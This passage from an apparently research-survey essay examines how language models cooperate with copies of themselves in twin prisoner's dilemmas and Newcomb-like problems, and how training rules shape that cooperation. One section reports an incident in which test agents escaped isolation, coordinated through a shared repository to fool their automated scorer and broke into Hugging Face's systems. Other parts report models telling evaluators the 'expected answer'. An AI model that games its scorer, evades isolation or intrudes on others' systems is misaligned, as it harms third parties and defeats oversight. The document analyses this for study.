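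This is the most direct evidence that models treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. If they had favoured copies as a kind of kin, they should have cooperated more with the correlated self than with the stranger, but they did not. Equal concern for every player would not explain the result either, because it gives a model no reason to attend to correlation. An altruistic explanation remains possible if models care more about players who think as they do.

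A model can also respond to correlation without good grounds. Some models in Kundu and colleagues' experiments cooperated on the basis of matching coin tosses. A model that responds to correlation could be following either EDT or FDT, and distinguishing the two would require a separate set of games.

The models also differed greatly. Za and colleagues report that the same instruction about "rationality" moved different model families in opposite directions. They don't attribute this to decision theory, but a possible explanation is that the word prompts the dominance argument in some models and an argument like Hofstadter's in others. After seeing a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios, they could forecast its behaviour in new ones, but on average their forecasts accounted for only about half of the variation (R² = 0.51, and 0.70 at best).

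### Models that are told they face themselves

An earlier experiment, Long and Teplica's *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), gave less orderly results. Models played a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally. The prompt described the opponent as "another AI agent" in one condition and gave the model's own name in the other, as in "You will play a game with GPT-4o."

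This was a lie in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In the prompt, Long and Teplica also instructed each model to prioritise the common good or its own payoff, or gave it no instruction about its goals. They ran 100 games for each of the nine combinations of these conditions.

For each point contributed, a player loses 0.2 and the other player gains 0.8, so within a single round contributing is worthwhile if either similarity or concern exceeds one quarter. A model that took its own name as a sign of similarity, or as a reason to care about the other player, should have contributed more. The table shows how much the name changed the average contribution when both players had the same instruction. The second study used new wording.

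| | Common good, first study | Common good, second study | Own payoff, first study | Own payoff, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, the models gave more to a supposed copy when the prompt told them to be selfish, and less when it told them to pursue the common good. For every model except Llama, gaps of two to three points appeared in the first round, before the players had seen each other's behaviour. Long and Teplica suggest that models with the cooperative instruction may have been wary of defection. They also noticed that models occasionally mentioned that both players had similar reasoning abilities. A model that follows Hofstadter's argument might then cooperate, while one that reasons from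 dominance would expect a capable opponent to defect.

The second study casts doubt on any explanation based on identity. In it, Long and Teplica no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution, and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. The largest effect of the name across all nine combinations fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. The increase under selfish instructions nearly disappeared for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 and became a decrease for the other two models.

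The repetition itself may have affected how the models played, apart from any effect of being told they faced themselves. In one game of the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 complained about "the SEVENTH reminder" of the rules and its opponent, and took the reminders as a sign that the game was competitive.

In a third study, each model actually played against itself, in groups of four instances with the same instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more under its own name when pursuing the common good, the opposite of its behaviour in the two-player games. Selfish instances of Qwen3 also contributed up to 2.5 points more, but selfish instances of Llama stopped contributing sooner, and GPT-4o showed no significant effect. Seven of the 12 comparisons were statistically significant.

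A model's name clearly affects play, but these results don't fit a steady preference for copies, which should push contributions in one direction. They also don't show models consistently reasoning from similarity. The name conveys both identity and likely behaviour, and the model has to work out what follows. Za and colleagues avoided that problem by varying the correlation separately. The game also lasts 20 rounds, and repeated play can give even a selfish CDT follower a reason to contribute.

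### Help for a model that cannot return it

Researchers can test for concern more directly by letting a model help another model that has no matching decision to make. The first model then has no reason to expect anything in return based on how the other is likely to reason.

Perrault and Wilder built such a test in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026). They told a model that it was one of many instances on a platform. Each instance paid 10 credits a round for its upkeep and would shut down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The model chose between two packages of work, which paid different numbers of credits to itself and to another instance. In the baseline version, the other instance would never learn about the choice. The researchers didn't tell the model to maximise its own credits, and they told it there was no correct answer.

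GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other instance's credits as highly as its own when the other was its "continuation", a "fork", or a different model with similar goals. This means w was 1, twice what the standard dilemma requires. It valued the credits of an instance with the same weights but a different history less, even though most copies of a model are related in this way.

Shared goals could explain part of this result. According to the prompt, instances might later spend credits on whatever goals they preferred, so an instance with similar goals would spend them on something the model approved of. A model can therefore give credits to a copy without caring about the copy itself.

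But shared goals cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol distinguished between a continuation and a fork. The prompts described both as having the same weights and context as the model, including its present choice, and differed only in which word they used. The model was often willing to let itself be shut down so that its continuation would receive 10,000 credits, but almost never for a fork. Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence of concern for the other instance that depends on how close the model considers it to be. Since the two were equally similar to the model and had the same goals, the label itself seems to have mattered.

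Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued almost every other instance's credits as highly as its own, whether or not the other was a copy, and it accepted its own shutdown to keep others running. The main exception was a model that had spent its spare resources on video games. Fable was more willing to let that model shut down. A model that applied this weighting in the standard dilemma would cooperate with a copy or a stranger, for a reason that is valid under CDT.

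These weightings depended heavily on the prompt. In another version, Perrault and Wilder told the model that it was in an evaluation used for training and that its reward was the number of credits it accumulated, averaged over many simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, GLM 5.3, became much more selfish, even towards copies. Fable began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other instances.

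Fable's response makes sense as a policy. If copies act alike across many simulations, a rule of giving to copies raises the average for all of them. This is the closest any of the three models came to cooperating on the grounds that copies follow the same rule, and it appeared only when the prompt made repeated play explicit. Perrault and Wilder caution that current models don't have stable dispositions in this area. That would help to explain why recent Claude models defected in *CoopEval*, where each model was told to maximise its own points and did not receive Perrault and Wilder's open-ended instruction.

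Reading models' reasoning is not a reliable substitute for such tests. Perrault and Wilder checked whether changes in behaviour came from responses that mentioned the relevant motive, such as reputation. They usually did for GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning traces were available. For GPT-5.6 Sol, only summaries were available, and several large changes in behaviour barely showed up in them. Kundu and colleagues' traces contain few appeals to the other player's welfare, but this is therefore only modest evidence that concern played no part.

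### Favouring one's own family

Models also differ in how they treat other agents while doing ordinary work. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested five models in seven work settings. In one, the model was using all of a shared computer's capacity, and a second agent could run nothing unless the model gave up some of its queued jobs. In another, an agent complained on a message channel that it was stuck on a difficult proof. Cassel and colleagues counted actions consistent with concern for the other agent, such as comforting it or giving it resources. Claude Opus 4.8 took such actions in 38% of cases, and the other models did so in 27% to 32%.

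Two of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did more for recipients from their own model family. Grok 4.3 did less for other instances of Grok. Averaged over the seven settings, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Claude's preference appeared in five settings but didn't replicate in one of those five. Gemini's came mainly from two settings.

Cassel and colleagues then changed the labels on the recipients. In a procurement task, Claude gave resources 51% of the time to a GPT-5.5 recipient labeled Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time to an Opus 4.8 recipient labeled GPT-5.5. Across the combinations of label and model, the label had a significant effect and the underlying model did not, even though the models behaved differently in the task.

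A label could matter because it suggests that the other agent reasons similarly. Cassel and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reasonably trust its own family more for that reason. But Claude didn't mention trust in its visible answers, and it rated the two models' abilities about equally. Its explanations did change with the label. In 76% of sessions where the other agent was labeled Claude, it said that sharing was efficient. In 87% of sessions with other labels, it justified keeping resources by saying that it needed to focus on its own task.

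This evidence seems to conflict with Za and colleagues' finding that identity adds nothing to correlation, but neither result refutes the other, because the experiments used different models and measured different things. In a strategic game, information about how the opponent will choose is useful, so correlation may affect a model's choice more than the name does. When a model is deciding whom to help, knowing that another model reasons similarly is less useful, and the name can still affect the decision.

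Some of Claude's behaviour resembles that of a player weighing another's interests against the drawbacks of helping, and it does not depend on the two agents reasoning alike. As a monitor, Claude always stepped in to stop one agent from abusing another if doing so left fewer than three other conversations unreviewed, but it stepped in less often as that number grew. It was also much more likely to abandon its own task for an agent that expressed severe distress.

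Cassel and colleagues are careful to call what they measured "apparent regard". A model might help because training made it helpful to everyone, because it assumes shared goals, or because it imitates human manners. Which reason applies matters less than it might seem in a prisoner's dilemma, because CDT will recommend cooperation if any of them leads the model to give the other player's payoff enough weight.

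### Likeness, understanding and kinship

Similar models may also do well together because they interpret each other well. Potter and colleagues found that pairs of models with similar internal activity cooperated more, but they defined cooperation broadly. In one game, a player gave a one-word hint and its partner had to guess a secret word. The most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar pairs, but neither player had anything to gain by defecting.

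Another of their games asked each player to guess two thirds of the average of both players' numbers, which rewards accurate prediction. In a third game, each player demanded a share of a dollar, and both got nothing if their demands added up to more than a dollar. Only their public goods game closely resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Each dollar put in the pool returned 65 cents to each player, so contributing a dollar cost a player 35 cents and gave the other player 65. The players also saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round, which gave them ordinary reasons to build trust.

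Cooperation was most strongly linked to similarity in the models' early layers, which process text first. Potter and colleagues think this may reflect a shared understanding of words and meanings. If so, this is another way similarity can help two players cooperate without concern for each other or the idea that one's choice is evidence about the other's.

Similarity and attachment are also hard to separate in research on people. Potter and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which people who responded similarly to videos were more likely to become friends, and others in which pairs with more synchronised brain activity cooperated better. Friends may cooperate because they think alike, because they like each other, or because each can predict what the other will do.

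Human twins come closest to the philosophers' example. In a prisoner's dilemma experiment published in 1999, the psychologists Nancy Segal and Scott Hershberger found that identical twins cooperated with each other more than fraternal twins did. Identical twins are more alike, so each has more reason to expect the other to make the same choice. But they are also more closely related and often emotionally closer, so each may care more about what the other gets.

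Evolutionary theory gives a clear example of this confound. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative if the benefit to the relative multiplied by the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost to the helper. Relatedness is 1 for identical twins and one half for fraternal twins. If players weighted the other's payoff by their relatedness, identical twins would cooperate in the standard dilemma, and fraternal twins would be exactly at the threshold for cooperating. An argument from similarity could predict the same difference.

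With language models, an experimenter can break this link by giving a stranger's name to a copy or a copy's name to a stranger, which is impossible with twins who grew up together.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

The most dramatic reports of models helping one another come from outside the laboratory games. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes how the agents worked together. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) brought the cases to a wider audience in November.

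Each agent had its own task, which was to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository. Many began looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

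Some agents risked their own tasks to get information for the other agents. In one type of experiment, an agent tried to crash the program it was supposed to attack, to see whether a modified version would replace it. If this failed, the agent could not recover the original and would almost certainly fail its task. Other agents set up scripts to send details of the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. These agents could not benefit from what the scripts revealed, and one called setting them up "altruistic".

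Many of the volunteers may have needed only a little concern for others, because they thought they had little to lose. They believed that the scorer would disqualify any agent that had already seen its flag by an illegitimate route. One such agent, which still had a large budget for further work, reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of success, and giving it up would raise the chances of 200 others by 1 percentage point each. The agent gives up 0.01 expected successes to provide 2, so it only needs to give each other agent's success 0.005 times the weight it gives its own.

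Agents with more to lose sometimes declined. The agent that first proposed the scripts planned a riskier version for its own submission, then estimated that it would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a more than 20% risk. It removed the script minutes before submitting.

Hundreds of the agents also had a common aim, to find a general way to deceive the scorer, so a discovery by one was useful to the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff for any given choice by the other player. But on the message board, an agent often lost almost nothing by sharing a discovery, and sharing could lead to further discoveries that helped it. METR noticed little explicit trading and no clear attempts to free-ride, but agents could benefit from the pool of information without bargaining.

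Communication is an even larger difference. Players in the twin dilemma cannot communicate, whereas these agents could ask each other for help, assign work and apply pressure. When one agent tried to postpone an experiment it had promised to run, another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds. An agent that gives in to such a message has responded to persuasion, and may not have considered its similarity to the sender.

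The cases also offer no comparison between copies and strangers. All the agents came from OpenAI's tests, and many were instances of the same model or of closely related ones. METR found that they often understood very terse messages immediately, perhaps because similar models were working on similar tasks. That would make it easier for copies to coordinate, but it doesn't explain why an agent would give up its own chances.

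Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin, whose analysis of the incident i24NEWS reported, suggests that the agents may have yielded because training makes models agreeable, or because they absorbed examples of self-sacrifice from human writing. He also suggests that developers may have trained agents in groups and rewarded them for shared success. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* develops this hypothesis. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents may have treated the whole group as a single self, in which case they were not sacrificing themselves for others.

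Perrault and Wilder propose distinguishing some of these motives by giving an agent and its copy opposed rewards. An agent that values its group as an end in itself should keep helping the copy, while one that helped only because the two had the same goals should stop.

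## What models say about Newcomb-like problems, and whether their play agrees

Researchers can also ask models directly about Newcomb-like problems. As models have become more capable, their answers have agreed with CDT less often, and nobody has established why. It is also unclear how well the answers predict behaviour, since a model that writes in favour of cooperating with a twin may still defect when it plays.

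### Questions about theories and questions about choices

In 2024, Oesterheld, Cooper, Kodama, Nguyen and Perez published *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Its successor, DTBench, has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, a decision theorist. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, 407 test capability and 130 test attitudes.

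A capability question has a correct answer. For example, if the question asks what CDT recommends in the twin prisoner's dilemma, the correct answer is "defect", even if the model thinks CDT is mistaken. An attitude question asks for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem or whether to cooperate with a twin. It has no agreed answer, so the scoring records only whether the model's choice fits EDT alone, CDT alone, both or neither.

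Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 capability questions correctly, missing about eight. Random guessing would score 40%.

A model can't choose to follow CDT without working out what CDT recommends, so its attitudes mean little if it doesn't understand the theories. A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, collected 5,760 answers to systematically varied Newcomb-like problems. The models were right on 93.8% of questions about EDT but only 48.7% of questions about CDT, and they favoured EDT about 84% of the time. Some of that preference may reflect a poor grasp of CDT, but that alone wouldn't explain why models that understood CDT better favoured EDT more.

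### The trend away from CDT

The 2024 study found that models with higher capability scores gave more answers that favoured EDT. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, the link also held for two general measures of ability, MMLU (a broad test of knowledge) and Chatbot Arena (a ranking based on users' votes).

Anthropic found the same relationship among its own models and reported it in two system cards, which are a developer's accounts of how it tested a new model. The first card covered Claude Opus 4.7. The second, *System Card* (2026), covered Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. For the second card, Anthropic also varied how much each model reasoned before answering. With more reasoning, models understood the theories better and agreed with EDT more often.

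In DTBench, the correlation between capability and preferring answers that go against CDT was 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across all the models it was 0.8, and it fell only to 0.78 without Anthropic's. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight line accounts for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Anthropic's models, 30% among OpenAI's and 64% overall.

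The Anthropic figure is less informative than it looks because attitudes among the company's flagship models correlate just as strongly with release date, and any two quantities that rise steadily from one release to the next will be closely correlated. A change in Anthropic's training could have shifted the models' attitudes while their reasoning improved for other reasons. DTBench's makers tested the effect of reasoning effort on the newest models, but the results were too noisy to show much, because extra effort hardly improved capability scores that were already high.

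The trend might also be an artefact of competence. If every model leaned towards EDT to the same degree, but weaker models often misread the problem and answered more or less at random, EDT scores would still rise with capability. The 2024 study tested this with groups of capability and attitude questions about the same scenario. If the artefact explained the whole trend, a model's attitude in a scenario would depend only on how well it understood that scenario. But its overall capability still helped to predict its attitude after the researchers controlled for its answers to the capability questions about that scenario. A few questions measure understanding only roughly, however, so the artefact may still explain part of the trend.

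### What an EDT score measures

On most DTBench questions, EDT and FDT recommend the same answer, so a rising EDT score could equally show growing agreement with FDT. Anthropic looked for signs of this in Mythos 5's answers to the attitude questions. At the highest effort setting, most of them mentioned FDT. In 102 answers, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend:

- In 90, it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared.
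- In 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

Anthropic suggests the trend may really be towards FDT. No expert had labelled the questions with FDT's recommendations, so these counts rely on the model's understanding of the theory. But models also tend to say they prefer FDT when asked directly. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred it 100 times out of 100.

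Emery Cooper, one of DTBench's makers, analyzed Claude Opus 4.7 and found a smaller role for FDT. Leaving aside some questions with a different problem, Cooper found 17 on which Opus did not fully agree with EDT. Cooper judged that EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of these, so Opus did not fully agree with either theory there. The theories clearly recommend different answers on only two. Of the remaining two questions, one mentioned EDT by name, which made it hard to say what a supporter of FDT should answer, and the other was unclear.

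The questions Cooper left aside are "confounded" attitude questions, which also measure something other than a preference between theories. In one, an AI assistant is helping a programmer called Alice build an agent and notices that her program will make the agent behave more as CDT prescribes than as EDT does. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus's answer was no all four times, which counts as a CDT answer. But a supporter of EDT could also answer no, for instance because Alice had not asked for any particular decision theory.

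Another 16 of Opus's answers that did not fully agree with EDT came from confounded questions. Cooper thinks Anthropic's published scores probably include these questions, which would make Claude models look less favourable to EDT than they are.

Another DTBench question mixes decision theory with opinions about a group of people. It cites a 2013 survey in which users of LessWrong, an online forum where FDT and related theories are popular, favored taking one box over taking two by about nine to one. It then asks whether, given this, the model agrees more with EDT or with CDT. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, chose CDT in 118 of 997 answers. In just over half of the reasoning traces behind those 118 answers, the model disparaged LessWrong, in one trace calling it "a hive mind".

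### Why more capable models might reject CDT

Models that reason better may find the case against CDT more convincing. That would leave open whether their agreement is evidence against CDT, and among people, experts are more likely to favor CDT. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 73% of the 48 decision theorists surveyed would take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and 21% would take one, while philosophers as a whole were much more evenly split. If understanding the arguments leads models away from CDT, it is odd that it hasn't done the same for specialists.

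Training text could explain the difference, because it includes the work of many people who are not academic philosophers. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found that every model it tried took one box. One reader noticed that some of the models called the predictor "Omega", the usual name on LessWrong but not among philosophers. But none of the models mentioned FDT, which the test's author found surprising if LessWrong was the source. More recent models often mention FDT, and Kimi's objections to CDT mostly favour FDT and its relatives over EDT, so the case for LessWrong's influence is stronger than it was in 2025.

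LessWrong's influence doesn't by itself explain why attitudes vary with capability, since weaker models were probably trained on the same forum. Perhaps larger models retain more of the specialised writing in their training data. Developers may also differ in how much of it they include, and some may train on text written by Claude, which would pass its opinions on to their models. These are guesses that outsiders can't easily check without knowing the training data.

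A shared source would also fit a broader pattern of agreement among models. The philosopher David Freeborn gave models the same survey that philosophers had answered in 2020. He found that most models often agree with each other even on questions that divide philosophers, according to Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take*.

Training several agents together is another candidate. Rewarding a group of copies for their joint success would encourage them to cooperate, and this might spread to their opinions on decision theory. But rewarding each copy for its own points may have the opposite effect. Kimi became more favourable to CDT when researchers trained it this way on twin dilemmas.

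Models may also give the answer they think somebody wants. One of DTBench's makers has suggested that Claude is predicting what Anthropic would prefer. A published excerpt shows how this could happen. Mythos 5 was asked about XOR blackmail, a problem in which EDT recommends paying a blackmailer while CDT and FDT recommend refusing. It recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, recalled which answer they defend, and wrote: "The expected answer: No." When a model answers an attitude question this way, its answer shows which view it takes to be correct or expected, which may differ from how it would choose with something at stake.

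Deference to philosophers, by contrast, pushes a model towards CDT, since more philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem than would take only one. In an informal test of models' philosophical views, Claude Fable took both boxes when given the standard prompt, but took one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers and consider its own position. Other highly capable models also changed some of their answers when given this instruction. Deference therefore can't explain the trend away from CDT, and may hide part of it.

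The result also makes it harder to say what Fable's view is. FDT recommends taking one box, so a model that names FDT as the correct theory every time should take one box however the prompt is worded.

### Stated views and play, model by model

Few models have both answered questions about decision theory and played a game that tests the answers. The table shows the closest matches.

| Model | Stated view | Play |
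|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Chooses EDT over CDT in most answers to the LessWrong question; never calls cooperating with a twin irrational (0 of 20) | Defects when nothing is said about similarity; always cooperates at high similarity scores |
| GPT-4o | Usually recommends one box | Mixes the two actions at every similarity score |
| GPT-5.2 | Takes one box | Usually defects when nothing is said about similarity |
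| GPT-5.6 Sol | Prefers FDT | Becomes more selfish, even towards copies, when told that its reward is its own credits |
| Claude Fable | Prefers FDT, but takes one or two boxes depending on the prompt | Gives freely to copies and strangers; favours its copies when told that its reward is its own credits |

Kimi's statements and play agree most closely. GPT-5.2's results are consistent because its prompt gave it no reason to expect its opponent to make the same choice it did.

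GPT-5.6 Sol's play is harder to reconcile with its stated view. In the version of Perrault and Wilder's experiment that rewarded a model for its own credits, FDT favours giving to copies if the copies all face the same choice and gain more than the giver loses. GPT-5.6 Sol names FDT as its preferred theory but moved away from such a rule. Fable 5.1 moved towards it, and Fable 5 also names FDT as its preferred theory. However, the experiment was not a twin dilemma, and GPT-5.6 Sol may not have thought of the other instances as facing the same choice.

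For other models, the only possible comparison is between one model's answers and a related model's play. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 all took one box. In Kundu and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated when the similarity score was high, but Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same generation as Opus 4.5, defected at a score of 100%. The answers of a company's largest model may therefore be a poor guide to how its smaller models play.

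Across many models, capability also seems to affect how they play less than it affects the opinions they state. In Affonso's repeated games, the company that made a model accounted for more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation. But repeated games in which the players aren't known to be copies test a model's general willingness to cooperate more than its view of CDT.

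### Endorsing cooperation and then defecting

If Lewis was right, a model that takes one box should also cooperate with its twin. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* mentions pilot results in which models cooperated with a twin less readily than they took one box. The essay discusses whether models' reasoning about such problems is "deep", meaning they apply one principle throughout, or "shallow", meaning they respond to familiar features of each problem.

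A model could do both without being inconsistent, because the usual payoffs differ. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 60% of the time, and that a near copy matches the player's choice 60% of the time, whichever act the player chooses. EDT then gives these expected payoffs:

| | Newcomb's problem | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| One box, or cooperate | $600,000 | 1.2 |
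| Two boxes, or defect | $401,000 | 1.8 |

At 60%, EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the threshold is barely over 50%, but defecting in this dilemma, where the threshold is 75%.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested how much the size of the prize matters by asking models what they would do if the opaque box could hold only $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while the other models that answered still took one. DeepSeek assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time and calculated expected winnings of $990.99 from one box and $1,010.01 from both. Grok got almost the same figures but still took one box.

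With the smaller prize, EDT recommends taking one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so a follower of EDT should switch here. Grok's choice of one box needs some other justification, such as a nearly perfect predictor or a rule of always taking one box. The essay nevertheless describes Grok's choice as more principled and suggests that models that switch were not reasoning from principle.

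GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku defected at 100% similarity, and the size of the payoffs can't explain defection against an exact copy. A prompt that resembles a textbook game may lead a model to repeat the textbook argument from dominance, and a question about Newcomb's problem may lead it to repeat what it has read about decision theory. Kimi's reasoning included both kinds of argument in a twin game from the first step of its training on such games. The prompt described two market stalls run by instances of the same model, each deciding whether to hold its price or slash it. Kimi called slashing dominant and predicted that both stalls would slash. It then considered Hofstadter's argument, rejected it because the other stall could still slash, and returned to it several times before holding its price.

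Kimi argued for holding partly by guessing why the prompt was written, reasoning that "Many similar LLM prompt engineering puzzles are designed to elicit this cooperation". The same kind of guess could have led it to defect if the prompt had looked more like an economics exercise.

A model's stated preferences can also be misleading about how much it cares for the other player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers to questions, then used them to predict play in the final round of several games, where there are no later rounds to consider. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted. If models overstate their generosity in the same way when they discuss a twin dilemma, some will recommend cooperating and then defect, whether or not they endorse CDT.

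Differences in reasoning effort make the comparison even less reliable. Epoch AI's DTBench figures come from models at their highest effort settings, while Kundu and colleagues ran their main games at low effort where they could choose the setting. More reasoning raised agreement with EDT in Anthropic's tests and made Gemini switch to cooperation at a lower similarity score in the games. A model that endorses cooperation on DTBench but defects in a game may therefore have done much less reasoning when it played.

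## Agents trained or selected by playing their copies

The experiments above tested language models that had already finished training. Researchers can also train agents on the dilemma itself, with copies as opponents. The cooperation rate then depends on how the training rule assigns credit for rewards, and some ordinary rules lead to defection while others lead to cooperation.

### Two slopes for one payoff

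Suppose one player cooperates with probability p and the other independently cooperates with probability q. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the first player's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q. In reinforcement learning, a program samples actions, records the resulting rewards, and adjusts the agent to make the better-rewarded actions more likely. On average, a typical update rule follows the slope of the expected reward, raising p if the reward rises with p and lowering p if the reward falls.

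If the training rule holds the copy's cooperation probability q fixed, the agent's expected payoff has a slope of −1 in its own cooperation probability p, so training lowers p. But the copy has the same weights, so q falls too. The agent earns an average of 1.9 against its copy when p = 0.9, but only 1.1 when p has fallen to 0.1. At every stage, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, so each reduction in p looks like an improvement even though the average payoff keeps falling.

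If both players' probabilities move together, q equals p and the expected payoff is 1 + p. The slope is now +1, so training leads to cooperation. Raising p still directly lowers the player's payoff by 1 per unit, but it also raises the payoff by 2 per unit because the copy's q rises with it.

Developers may choose between these slopes without noticing, because the choice depends on how they set up the training:

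| Set-up | Expected reward that the rule tries to raise | Slope in p | What training teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, each player credited with its own reward | 1 − p + 2q, with q fixed | −1 | Defection |
| Separate draws, both players credited with the sum of the rewards | 2 + p + q, with q fixed | +1 | Cooperation |
| One sampled action used for both players | 1 + p | +1 | Cooperation |

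A developer might use one sampled action for both players to save computing time, or do so by accident if a server returns a stored reply.

Choosing which slope the training rule follows raises the same dispute as the one between CDT and its rivals. Holding q fixed treats the copy's behaviour as something the player cannot change, as CDT does, while moving p and q together treats the policy as shared by both players, as FDT does. When a single action is sampled for both players, EDT also recommends cooperating, as it does for copies that share a seed.

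Crediting both players with the sum of their points, by contrast, changes the agent's goal. The agent learns to value the other player's points as highly as its own, and a CDT follower with that goal would also cooperate. Three agents could therefore cooperate equally often after training for very different reasons.

### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) proved a general result about value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly pick the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability x. The predictor knows the agent's policy but not its random draw, and fills the opaque box with the same probability x. Taking one box pays 10x on average and taking both pays 10x + 5. The policy's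 overall average is 5 + 5x, so the best policy is always to take one box, which earns an average of 10. But the learner compares the average rewards of the two actions, and taking both boxes pays 5 more whatever x is.

If such a learner keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, meaning that every action the policy takes has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows the policy. In this problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5. Bell and colleagues show that in a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. The learner can therefore settle only on defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

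A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result. If it never tries defecting, it never discovers that a lone defection yields 3, so it can settle on cooperation. Exploration also doesn't reliably show what would happen if the agent changed its policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that random exploration can mislead an agent when exploring an action has different results from taking it reliably, and that the troublesome cases seem to involve another part of the environment that behaves like the agent. A copy is the clearest example, because it keeps cooperating when the agent defects once to explore, but not when the agent defects habitually.

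Old records can mislead a learner in the opposite direction. Suppose that half of its games come from a period when both copies cooperated with probability 0.9, and half from a period when both did so with probability 0.1. Most of the games in which the learner cooperated come from the first period, when its copy usually cooperated too. In the combined records, the average payoff is 1.64 for cooperation and 1.36 for defection. These are also the expected payoffs for a copy that does not know which of the two policies it has. A learner that used these averages would start to favour cooperation, but if it then settled on a policy, defection would have the higher average payoff in its newer records.

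Learners can also assign values to whole policies, rather than to actions under their current policy. An agent could cooperate with its copy for a long run of games, then defect for another, and compare its average payoffs, which would be 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier studies, this kind of learning usually converged to the policy that EDT ranks highest. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a short proof that a learner that repeats what has worked well ends up following EDT.

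*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that taking one box is clearly optimal once Newcomb's problem is formalised as an environment that responds to the agent's hypothetical behaviour. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that finds this policy by considering a set of possible models of its environment and choosing the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. So far the method is a proof of concept for small problems with a limited number of outcomes.

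Rewards may also come from an overseer who estimates how good an action was. Oesterheld (2019) shows that the situation then determines whether the agent's decision theory or the overseer's describes the agent's behaviour. For example, an overseer who scores actions in the twin dilemma using CDT would give defection 1 point more than cooperation. An agent that wanted only a high score would then learn to defect, even if it followed EDT itself.

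### Language models trained against themselves

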